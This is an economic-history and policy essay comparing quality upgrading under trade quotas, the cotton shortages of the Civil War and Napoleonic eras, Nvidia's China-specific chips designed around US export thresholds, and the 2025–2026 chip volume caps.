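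de Melo and Winters also explain why upgrading might fail to happen. The usual prediction assumes that exporters can trade licences freely and want to maximise profit. Korean negotiators cared more about protecting the country's foreign-currency earnings, and when a government allocates licences with that aim and forbids trading, the predicted shift can reverse. Retooling for better shoes may also have cost too much for a four-year agreement. Both points apply to chips, whose buyers and sellers often answer to governments with aims other than profit.

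### A changed mix and a better product

Boorstein and Feenstra note that "quality" in their study refers only to the mix of steel products. A steel quota can raise average quality without any mill changing its products, because Americans order more stainless sheet and fewer plain rods. Average quality can also rise because licences pass to firms that already made better goods. Neither change adds to the industry's know-how, and both can reverse as soon as the cap ends, as the change in the steel mix did in 1971.

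Real improvement means that a producer makes something it could not make before. Japanese cars fall in between, because firms did most of their upgrading by adding features to existing models, but they already knew how to fit power steering. Clothing after 2005 is a poor test of real improvement, because one year is too short for much redesign. Fan, Li and Yeaple, cited by Bernhofen and colleagues, studied a slower process, in which Chinese exporters raised the prices of their varied goods over the five years from 2001. They attribute the increase to cheaper imported materials, which left exporters more to spend on better designs. In that case, better access to foreign inputs drove the improvement, rather than scarcity.

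Averages therefore cannot show whether a chip cap has led firms to learn. If a cap on units leads Chinese buyers to order only the fastest model available, the average imported chip gets faster without any Chinese engineer learning to build one. To detect learning, researchers have to follow a particular firm over time and test whether its best chip has improved, or the computation it needs for a fixed task has fallen, by more than it would have without the cap.

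A country under a clothing quota can also raise productivity without better goods or new knowledge, by giving the same number of licences to better firms. In Khandelwal and colleagues' simulation, this reallocation raises productivity by more than abolishing the quota afterwards does. A government with a fixed stock of chips could likewise get more from it by moving chips from idle or badly run data centres to its most capable developers. It can make that gain only once, and China's record with export licences suggests that doing so may take decades.

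## Two nineteenth-century supply cut-offs

The quotas on cars, steel and clothing restricted sellers, and economists studied what happened to the goods they sold. An AI laboratory short of chips is a buyer that needs them to make something else, so the closest evidence comes from industries that lost an input. Two such cases involve cotton. Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, studied British mills that lost most of their American cotton during the Civil War of 1861–65. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied French regions that lost cheap access to British yarn during the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15.

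### Where scarcity sends inventors

The theory of directed technical change goes back to John Hicks, who proposed in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) shows that another force can outweigh this one. An invention that improves the use of an input earns more when people use a lot of that input, and they use less of it when it is scarce. Acemoglu calls the two forces the price effect and the market size effect.

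Which force is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers replace one input with another. A 1 percent fall in an input's relative price raises its relative use by about 2 percent if σ is 2, but only about half a percent if σ is 0.5.

Suppose the supply of one input halves while the supply of the other stays the same. With σ at 0.5, buyers cannot easily replace the scarce input, and its relative price quadruples. They now buy half as much at four times the price, so their spending on it doubles relative to the other input. With σ at 2, buyers switch more easily, so the relative price rises by only 41 percent and relative spending falls by 29 percent. In the model, a machine maker's profits rise with customers' spending on the input the machine handles, so inventors shift toward the scarce input when σ is 0.5 and away from it when σ is 2.

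In a 2013 draft, Hanlon gives the long-run results for two inputs as

N₁/N₂ = (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ – 1) and c₁/c₂ = (Z₁/Z₂)^(σ – 2),

where Z is the quantity of an input, N is the number of machine designs suited to it, and c is its price. In words, a cut in the supply of an input draws invention towards that input only if σ is below 1. If σ is above 1, inventors turn to the substitute. If σ is above 2, they improve the substitute so much that it ends up relatively more expensive than before, even though it has become relatively more plentiful. The table applies the formulas to an input whose supply halves, with every figure measured relative to the other input.

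| σ | Price at first | Technology in the long run | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1.41 times | 2.83 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 | 1.41 times | half | unchanged |
| 3 | 1.26 times | a quarter | half |

A chip cap affects at least two pairs of inputs, and σ probably differs between them. Imported and home-made chips do much the same job, so σ is probably high, and the theory predicts that invention will shift towards the home-made ones. Computing power and researchers' labour are harder to substitute for each other. If σ is below 1 for that pair, the theory predicts that scarcity will also draw invention towards algorithms that need less computation, and if it is above 1, the opposite.

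### Britain without American cotton

Britain could not grow cotton, and in 1860 it bought 77 percent of its supply from the United States and 17 percent from India. The Union navy began blockading Southern ports in April 1861, and Hanlon reports that the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. India's share of imports rose to 74 percent in 1862. The episode is a good test because the size of the war surprised the mills and the British government hardly intervened.

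Indian cotton was a poor replacement for American cotton. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, and the gins that removed seeds from American cotton cut Indian fibres short. Merchants added dirt and salt water to increase the weight, and shippers pressed the cotton into tight bales. Gins removed the seeds, openers and scutchers loosened and cleaned the fibres, and carding machines took out more of the dirt.

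Hanlon collected British patent records for 1855 to 1876 and compared these three types of machine with 19 other types of preparation and spinning technology. The three types made up about 4 to 6 percent of the patents before the war, more than 15 percent during it, and 6 percent again by 1867. Patents for them roughly tripled relative to the other types. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since such patents were unusually rare just before the war, perhaps because the Indian Rebellion of 1857–58 had disrupted supplies. Patents that their owners paid to renew after three years, a sign that the patents were valuable, also increased, though that result is statistically less certain.

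Inventors began with the easiest changes. Patents for carding machines rose first, because many covered parts that mills could fit to machines they already had. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, received orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Gins took longer, and gin patents peaked in 1863–64. Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war, then went through four designs in four years.

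The new machines made Indian cotton more usable, but they only slightly increased the yarn spun from each pound. Hanlon estimates that spinners initially wasted 22 percent of Indian cotton, compared with 9.6 percent of other cotton. By 1866–68 they wasted between 15.5 and 17.9 percent, so each pound of Indian cotton yielded about 5 to 8 percent more yarn. That gain was small compared with the shortage, which had cut output by up to half. The 2013 draft notes that a given amount of cloth needs a nearly fixed amount of cotton. An AI developer can save more, because a better algorithm can reduce the computation a task needs by far more than 8 percent.

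The price of Indian cotton relative to low-grade American cotton moved as the theory predicts for a high σ. It fell sharply, reaching its lowest point in early 1862, and began to recover that October. From 1863 to 1874 it was at or above its pre-war level, although Indian cotton was much more plentiful relative to American cotton than before. In 1866 Britain imported about 1.87 million bales of Indian cotton, five times as many as in 1858, when the rebellion had made it scarce, but the relative price was similar in both years. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors gave these smaller suppliers little attention, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

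Douglas Irwin had earlier estimated σ between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. At that value, the formula implies that the relative price returns almost exactly to its old level, which is close to what happened. Hanlon's estimate is above 5.5, but it rests on few observations, and Hanlon does not consider any of the estimates precise enough to test the theory.

The recovery began before gin patents peaked, which raises some doubt about whether inventions caused it. Hanlon answers that cotton could be stored for up to a year, so traders who expected better machines would have bid up the price in advance. Hanlon also acknowledges that machine makers may have improved their designs simply by making more machines. The study cannot separate this learning by doing from a deliberate response to prices.

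Because the study compares types of machine, it shows how the shortage changed the direction of invention, but not that British industry was better off for it. In a separate study, Hanlon found that the population of British cotton towns grew 7 to 13 percentage points less than that of other towns over the decade from 1861. Growth later returned to normal, but the towns never made up the loss.

### French spinners behind the blockade

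In the French case, the cut-off protected domestic producers, as today's chip controls protect Huawei. British inventors had mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while France had 900. When the Napoleonic blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London.

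France had tried to copy the technology. According to Juhász, the state sent industrial spies and subsidised British machine builders, while mill owners recruited British engineers. But Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. The French could get the designs more easily than the skill of running the machines, which workers learned on the job.

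War began to disrupt trade in 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon ordered the whole Continent to stop admitting British goods. The goods still got in, but by longer routes. French troops guarded the northern coasts well, while the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and a revolt in Spain opened another route from 1808. Smugglers therefore brought goods through places such as Malta and Gibraltar. This made British yarn much more expensive to deliver to northern France but changed the cost of delivery to the south little.

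Juhász traced these routes from ship movements in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper, and calculated the cheapest path from London to each French department, or administrative district. The average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres over land to 1,055. Juhász then compared spinning capacity in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. The number of spindles in the French Empire, each spinning one thread, rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, mostly in the north. A department at the 75th percentile for increase in distance from London gained more capacity than one at the 25th percentile, and the difference was about as large as the average department's entire capacity in 1812.

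A general boom in the north could have produced the same pattern, so Juhász looked at wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new technology to adopt. Neither grew faster where protection was stronger. Raw cotton became more expensive throughout the Empire, which should have held back cotton spinning. Napoleon disliked depending on imported cotton, and in 1810 he offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax.

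Protection led to more machines, but the share of newer types rose no faster in the more protected departments. In the early years of the wars, most of the extra capacity came from new firms. The study therefore shows that protection can help a country adopt a technology that already exists elsewhere, but it offers no evidence that protection made French spinners inventive.

The protected regions kept their advantage within France. Juhász estimates that each extra spindle a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France's total grew from about 1 million spindles to 3 million and then almost 5 million over the same years, so the protected regions roughly kept their share. The exact multiples are uncertain because the change in trade routes is a fairly weak statistical predictor of capacity in 1812. Firms in departments with more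 spindles in 1812 also produced more per worker in 1840. Industrial output per person was higher in those departments in 1860, but the difference was no longer detectable by 1896.

Half a century after the blockade, France had a large cotton industry, but it still lagged well behind Britain's. The industry's survival at home does not show that it could compete, because France and Britain put up trade barriers after the wars. Juhász points instead to exports. France had been a net importer of cotton goods before the wars, and by 1828 they made up 7.5 percent of its exports. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a post by a pseudonymous economic history blogger, quotes less favourable figures. In the late 1850s, French cotton spinners produced only about 40 percent as much per worker as British ones. French yarn and cloth cost about 25 percent more,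 although French wages were more than a third lower.

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2024) examines how the need to reorganise production around a new technology can delay the gains from it. In spinning, firms had to move work from homes into factories.

O'Rourke estimates in *The Worldwide Economic Impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* that the wars also caused France an annual welfare loss of 3 to 4 percent, about twice Britain's. The growth of cotton spinning offset only part of that loss.

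### How a chip cap differs

The cotton shortage lasted about four years and the disruption of French trade about ten. American controls on advanced chips for China began in October 2022, so they have lasted about as long as the Civil War. Mills use up cotton as they spin it, so they felt the shortage within months. Chips work for years, so a cap mainly slows the growth of a buyer's stock, and the pressure to adapt builds more gradually.

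Inventors also respond to how long they expect a shortage to last. *The Economist* warned in August 1862 that Southern cotton might be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever", because many people doubted that the South could grow as much without slavery. Chinese firms that expect the controls to stay have a similar reason to invest. But learning to make advanced chips takes much longer than designing a new gin, which inventors could do in one to three years.

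Mills could also switch to Indian cotton, since India already exported it and its farmers could plant more. A Chinese developer that loses access to American chips depends on domestic factories, and the United States and its allies restrict the machinery those factories can buy. Britain similarly banned the export of spinning machines, but they were simple enough for French workshops to build. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, so new firms could enter the industry easily, whereas an advanced chip plant costs billions of dollars.

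Chinese chipmakers, much like the French spinners, have an existing technology to copy. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász says that protection of this kind "really only" works for countries behind the technological frontier. She cautions that companies now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so a country might catch up faster today without protection. Export controls on chipmaking equipment and expertise are meant to prevent such transfers.

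Another difference is that AI researchers need the capped chips for their experiments. An engineer could design a gin for Indian cotton without American cotton, and in Hanlon's version of the model inventors pay for research out of general output. Neither cotton study can therefore show whether a cap speeds up or slows the search for better algorithms.

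## Nvidia's chips for China under performance thresholds

Chinese AI developers faced a milder restriction than the mills and spinners in the cotton cases, who lost most of an input at once. From October 2022, the United States imposed a performance threshold, which limited how powerful each chip sold to China could be but not how many chips developers could buy. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, kept selling to China by redesigning its products to fit each new limit. A performance threshold affects quality very differently from a quota.

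### Slower links at full speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence, which the agency would normally refuse, if its links to other devices could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in total and its computing speed reached 4,800 on the measure the agency later named total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of calculations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800.

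Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992, and its newer H100 scored more than three times the limit. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could make either chip legal by bringing it below one of them. Cutting computing speed by 4 percent would have been enough for the A100, but the H100 would have needed a 70 percent cut. Nvidia instead slowed the links on both chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

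According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a Washington think tank report that draws on government and industry sources, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips and can switch off defective ones by blowing tiny fuses. It turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their connections to other chips. The H800 needed only minor redesign.

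According to CSIS, officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not change the rule until October 2023. Over roughly that year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although some of that was for chips with little use in AI. CSIS also cites reporting by *The Information* that the A800 and H800 were so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle.

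### The density test and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for link speed, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones. For example, cutting an H100 into seven equal parts would give seven chips with a TPP of about 2,260 each, well under the 4,800 limit. Each would still have the H100's density of 19.4, so the new test would apply.

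The table shows how the two measures combined for chips meant for data centres.

| TPP | No restriction | Advance notice to the agency | Licence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

Within weeks Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China. The most powerful, the H20, does 148 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 line. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 line under which density does not matter. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) described Nvidia as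 "perfectly straddling the line" in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*. Nvidia could have built a faster chip in the tier that required only advance notice, but the agency had 25 days to object to each notice, so an unrestricted design carried less risk.

The density test also made the H20 wasteful to produce. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs an area of at least 740 square millimetres to stay under a density of 3.2. Nvidia used a piece of silicon as large as the H100's to make a chip that was 85 percent slower.

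The next table compares each chip made for China with the unrestricted chip it was based on. Speed is in trillions of calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. Memory figures for the A100 and A800 are for the 80-gigabyte versions.

| Chip | Limit Nvidia designed it to avoid | Speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | None | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
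| A800 | 2022: links of 600 GB/s | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | None | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 2022: links of 600 GB/s | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2023: TPP of 2,400, density of 3.2 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

Nvidia slowed the links between chips and kept their computing speed while the rule tested links, then restored the links to 900 gigabytes a second and cut computing speed once the rule stopped testing them. The change of rule is the most plausible reason for the switch, because the seller and the market stayed the same. Neither version of the rule tested memory bandwidth, and the H20 has about a fifth more of it than the H100. One cut doesn't fit the pattern. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on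 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use and AI developers seldom need.

### Why the H20 ran models so well

Patel and colleagues estimated that the H20 would run language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100, although its rated speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. Most of that advantage comes from its memory, because a chip generating text for a single user is limited by how fast it can read the model's parameters. If the parameters take up 67 gigabytes, the H100 can read them 50 times a second and the H20 60 times.

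The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them but must do more calculations for each extra user. A model stored in 16-bit numbers needs roughly one calculation per user for each byte the chip reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H20 can do 37 calculations and the H100 can do 295. By this estimate, the H20 produces more total text than the H100 until about 44 people share the chip. The actual number is probably higher, since the chip must also read each user's conversation from memory. Training processes large amounts of text at once, so it benefits much more from the H100's faster calculation.

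Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* reported that a server with eight H20s cost about $200,000, compared with $280,000 for one with eight H800s. H20 buyers therefore paid 4.8 times as much per unit of computing speed but 40 percent less per unit of memory bandwidth. The comparison is rough because Nvidia sold the H20 when Chinese buyers could no longer legally order the H800.

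heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* reports that Chinese companies first rejected Nvidia's export chips, then ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By then some buyers may also have been stocking up because they expected a ban.

### How a threshold differs from a quota

A performance threshold limits the speed of each chip, whereas a unit quota limits the number of chips and creates a licence premium that makes better ones relatively cheaper. Chips below the threshold need no licence, so no such premium shifts sales towards faster chips. The fastest chips leave the market, sellers offer chips just below the threshold, and average speed falls.

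Buyers can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. Suppose a developer planned to train a model on 1,000 H800s, in 125 servers costing $35 million. Matching their rated speed takes about 6,680 H20s, in 835 servers costing $167 million. At the chips' rated power, the H20s would also use nearly four times as much electricity. Most developers would settle for less computing than they had planned, but they would probably still buy more chips. When a model runs for few users at a time, its speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and about 840 H20s can replace the 1,000 H800s. The threshold therefore increases the number of chips developers need for training but can reduce the number they need for running models.

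Chinese buyers ordered H20s in large numbers despite the cost of training on them. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025, nearly all from before a licence requirement took effect on 9 April. At the $12,000 to $15,000 per chip that Tom's Hardware reported a year earlier, that would be 300,000 to 380,000 chips. Fear of a ban may have inflated these sales.

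A threshold also protects different home producers than a quota on units does. Under a quota, imports shift towards the best models, and home producers gain most at the cheap end of the market. A threshold bars foreign sellers from offering anything above the line, so a home producer that can build a faster chip faces no legal foreign competition. Tom's Hardware judged the H20 such a large step down that Huawei's Ascend 910B, at about $17,000, had become "surprisingly competitive". Nvidia priced the H20 below the 910B.

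Quotas and thresholds both lead sellers to improve whatever the rule leaves out. The American steel agreement limited tons, so exporters shipped steel worth more per ton. Nvidia similarly shipped faster memory under the 2023 rule, which measured calculations and chip area. Regulators can add the missing attribute to the rule, but sellers then look for another. The Bureau of Industry and Security added density, which its 2023 material describes as a way to "preempt future workarounds". This stopped buyers from combining small, dense chips but did not restrict memory.

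### Limits on memory, and the reversals of 2025

In 2024 the agency restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory's package. The rule slowed China's own chip production, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese chipmakers could not buy the newer kinds of this memory for their own designs, while Chinese data centres could still get 96 gigabytes of it in every Nvidia H20.

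In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two (NVIDIA, 2025). It cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use these chips in a supercomputer. The L20 and L2 do not fit the description because they have much slower memory and no direct links between chips. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a policy group that believed the Chinese internet company Tencent was already using H20s at a site for training a large model, probably in violation of existing limits on supercomputers. The H20's fast links make such a cluster practical, though slow for its size.

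Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for H20s it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. In July the administration reversed its decision as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025). *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the U.S. government then announced it would take 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, and that China warned its companies against buying the chips. A percentage charge, like the tariff in the earlier example, leaves the relative price of better and basic chips unchanged.

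A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.4 years. The H20's TPP is less than half that of the A100 from 2020, about a seventh of the H100's and less than a twenty-third of the B300's, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025. Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 years, so the H20 falls behind more slowly at running models than at training them.

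In December 2025 the United States agreed to let approved customers in China buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25 percent fee. It eased its licensing policy to match in January 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap in speed between the best American chip and the best one China could buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, and the gap in speed per dollar from 5.16 times to 2.57 times.

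They find the same gap in rated speed, 3.54, for the 2022 rule, because the H800 is as fast as the H200. But that calculation counts only chips Nvidia actually made. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could have slowed the links on a B300 and sold it in China at its full rated speed, which would have closed the gap.

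## Volume caps on chips, 2025 and 2026

Until 2025, American rules limited how powerful an exported AI chip could be, but not how many chips could be exported. In January 2025 the US government published its first limits on quantity, and a year later it capped the number of chips going to China. These caps are the closest equivalent in the chip trade to the quotas on cars, steel and clothing, but they offer almost no evidence about quality upgrading, because the government withdrew the first cap before anyone had to comply with it and recorded sales to China stayed far below the second.

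### Country allocations in the AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule in its last week in office. The rule let close allies keep buying chips without limit, kept China under the existing near-ban, and capped imports by the countries in between, including India, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each of these countries could import a total equivalent to 50,000 advanced AI chips. A government that signed a security arrangement with Washington could double its country's cap.

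The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency counted these allocations in total processing performance (TPP). An allocation equivalent to 50,000 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,824, comes to about 790 million TPP. The unit matters because chips keep getting faster. Nvidia's B300 has more than three times the H100's TPP, so a country with a cap of 50,000 chips could have got more than three times the computing power by ordering B300s. An allocation of 790 million TPP covers fewer than 15,000 B300s.

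Much of the trade fell outside the caps. They did not count orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or chips for "validated end users", companies whose data centres the agency had approved in advance after checking their security. Approved companies based in close allies could build in a capped country without using any of its allocation, and approved companies from elsewhere received their own allocation. If a country's cap had become tight, its largest firms would have had a strong reason to seek approval. Firms would therefore most likely have responded to scarcity by spending on security and paperwork, as the rule's designers wanted.

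Exporters had 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the allocations never limited anyone's purchases. The administration later turned to promoting exports of American AI hardware and software as a package.

### What the 50 percent counts

The cap on China came with the decision to let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is close to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000.

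Two details prevent the kind of redesign that Nvidia used under the earlier thresholds. The memory limit covers every memory chip the processor can reach, except memory reached over links that the agency measures separately. Only chips already on the American market when the agency published the rule are eligible, so Nvidia cannot design a new one for China as it did with the H20.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not exceed 50 percent of American sales. Published accounts differ on how to measure those sales. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a limit on the number of units of each chip. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that sales may be measured in either units or performance. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*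 (2026), from the law firm Covington, interprets the limit as applying to the combined total processing performance (TPP) of identical chips.

The regulation measures the cap in TPP. It compares the aggregate TPP exported to China or Macau with the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities", counting from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States. Confusion about this probably comes from the agency's introduction to the rule, which refers more loosely to shipments of "the product". Where the two differ, the regulation governs.

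A cap on total TPP is usually equivalent to a cap on the number of chips. Every H200 has the same TPP, so half the TPP of all American H200s is half the number of H200s. The regulation also identifies a chip by its specifications, including speed, memory and power. An H200 with different memory would arguably be a separate product with no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

Other features of the regulation matter more than the cap's unit. Each model has its own cap, so an exporter cannot give up some H200s to ship more MI325Xs. The cap is also a running total, whereas Japan's carmakers received a new allowance every year. It grows only if American customers buy more of the same chip, and most of those customers have moved on to newer chips. Covington's summary refers to chips "exported under the license", which would apply the cap to each licence separately and let several licences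 add up to more than half. That phrase is not in the regulation, and the agency's reference to "aggregate shipments" suggests a single total across all licences.

Officials can still approve exports above the cap, because an exporter that cannot meet the conditions faces only a presumption of denial. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy that the administration can change at any time. Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. CNAS doubts that anyone could certify this honestly while advanced factories and memory makers had more orders than they could fill. A strict reading of this condition could block all exports, including those well under the 50 percent limit.

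The United States collects the 25 percent charge as an import duty, perhaps because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, and the rule requires an independent laboratory to test samples in the United States before the chips go to China. Importers pay the duty when the chips arrive in the United States. Chips for American data centres are exempt.

### How many chips the cap allowed

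CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025, perhaps 2 million of them H200s. If 85 percent of those H200s went to American customers, the H200 cap is half of 1.7 million, or 850,000. The MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 890,000. Both main inputs are rough, since CNAS inferred the H200's share of sales from its launch date and the American share from data on where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025.

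The total could be much higher, because the older H100 and several AMD chips also meet the technical limits and each has its own cap. CNAS puts the total for all eligible chips at the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s. It uses the lower figure because it expects the government to license only chips that bring in the 25 percent duty, which applies only to the H200 and MI325X.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, also uses the 890,000 figure and calculates that exporting that many H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of at most about 350,000 H200s. CNAS estimates that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the IAPS baseline looks more like one year's output than China's total installed processing power.

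Demand was well above the cap. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) mentions reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s. Phillips-Robins advised the US commerce secretary until 2025. If those orders were genuine and nothing else had limited sales, a cap of 850,000 would have cut H200 purchases by more than half. That is a far tighter limit than the one on Japanese cars in its first year.

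### Counting chips and counting computing power

The effect of such a cap on chip quality depends on the unit the cap is set in. The table uses real chips to show how much, assuming a single cap on all exports to China instead of a separate cap for each chip model. It compares a limit of 100,000 chips with a limit of 1.58 billion TPP, the total for 100,000 H200s. In each row, the buyer uses the whole allowance on one model. Total memory bandwidth is in thousands of terabytes a second.

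| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 100,000 chips: total TPP | 100,000 chips: total bandwidth | 1.58 billion TPP: chips | 1.58 billion TPP: total bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 1.58 billion | 335 | 100,000 | 335 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 1.58 billion | 480 | 100,000 | 480 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 | 2.09 billion | 600 | 75,700 | 454 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.24 billion | 400 | 668,000 | 2,670 |

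If the cap counts chips, a buyer who chooses the MI325X over the H200 gets 32 percent more computing power and 25 percent more memory bandwidth from the same allowance. If scarcity makes a licence to ship one chip worth $10,000, the licence adds 63 cents to the price of each unit of TPP on an H200, 48 cents on an MI325X and more than $4 on an H20. Buyers therefore have a strong reason to buy the most powerful chip the threshold allows.

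If the cap is measured in TPP, the licence adds the same premium of 63 cents per unit of TPP to every chip, or $10,000 on an H200, about $13,200 on an MI325X and $1,500 on an H20. That leaves memory bandwidth as the feature worth improving. For the same TPP, the H200 offers 43 percent more bandwidth than the H100, and the H20 offers more than five times as much as the H200.

Few buyers would fill their whole allowance with H20s, since 668,000 of them would cost between $8 billion and $10 billion at 2024 prices. But a company that mainly runs models rather than training them could use part of its allowance on H20s. A TPP cap therefore limits training much more effectively than it limits running finished models. A regulator could fix this by also capping total memory bandwidth.

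The actual H200 rule leaves little room for either kind of substitution. Each model has its own cap, so buyers cannot use one model's allowance to buy another. The list of eligible chips is closed, so sellers cannot introduce a better one. The narrower categories of the later steel quotas limited upgrading in the same way. Buyers would probably take the H200 and MI325X first, then weaker chips as each allowance ran out, so average quality would fall as the number of chips bought rose.

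### What reached China

Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 from the start. CNAS reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told import agents the chip was not permitted, and that the government had told technology companies not to buy it "unless necessary". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that an American export enforcement official told Congress at the end of February that Nvidia had sold none to China. A week later, Reuters' *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips.

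By May, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reports that no chips had shipped. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by mid-July more companies held licences but deliveries were still negligible.

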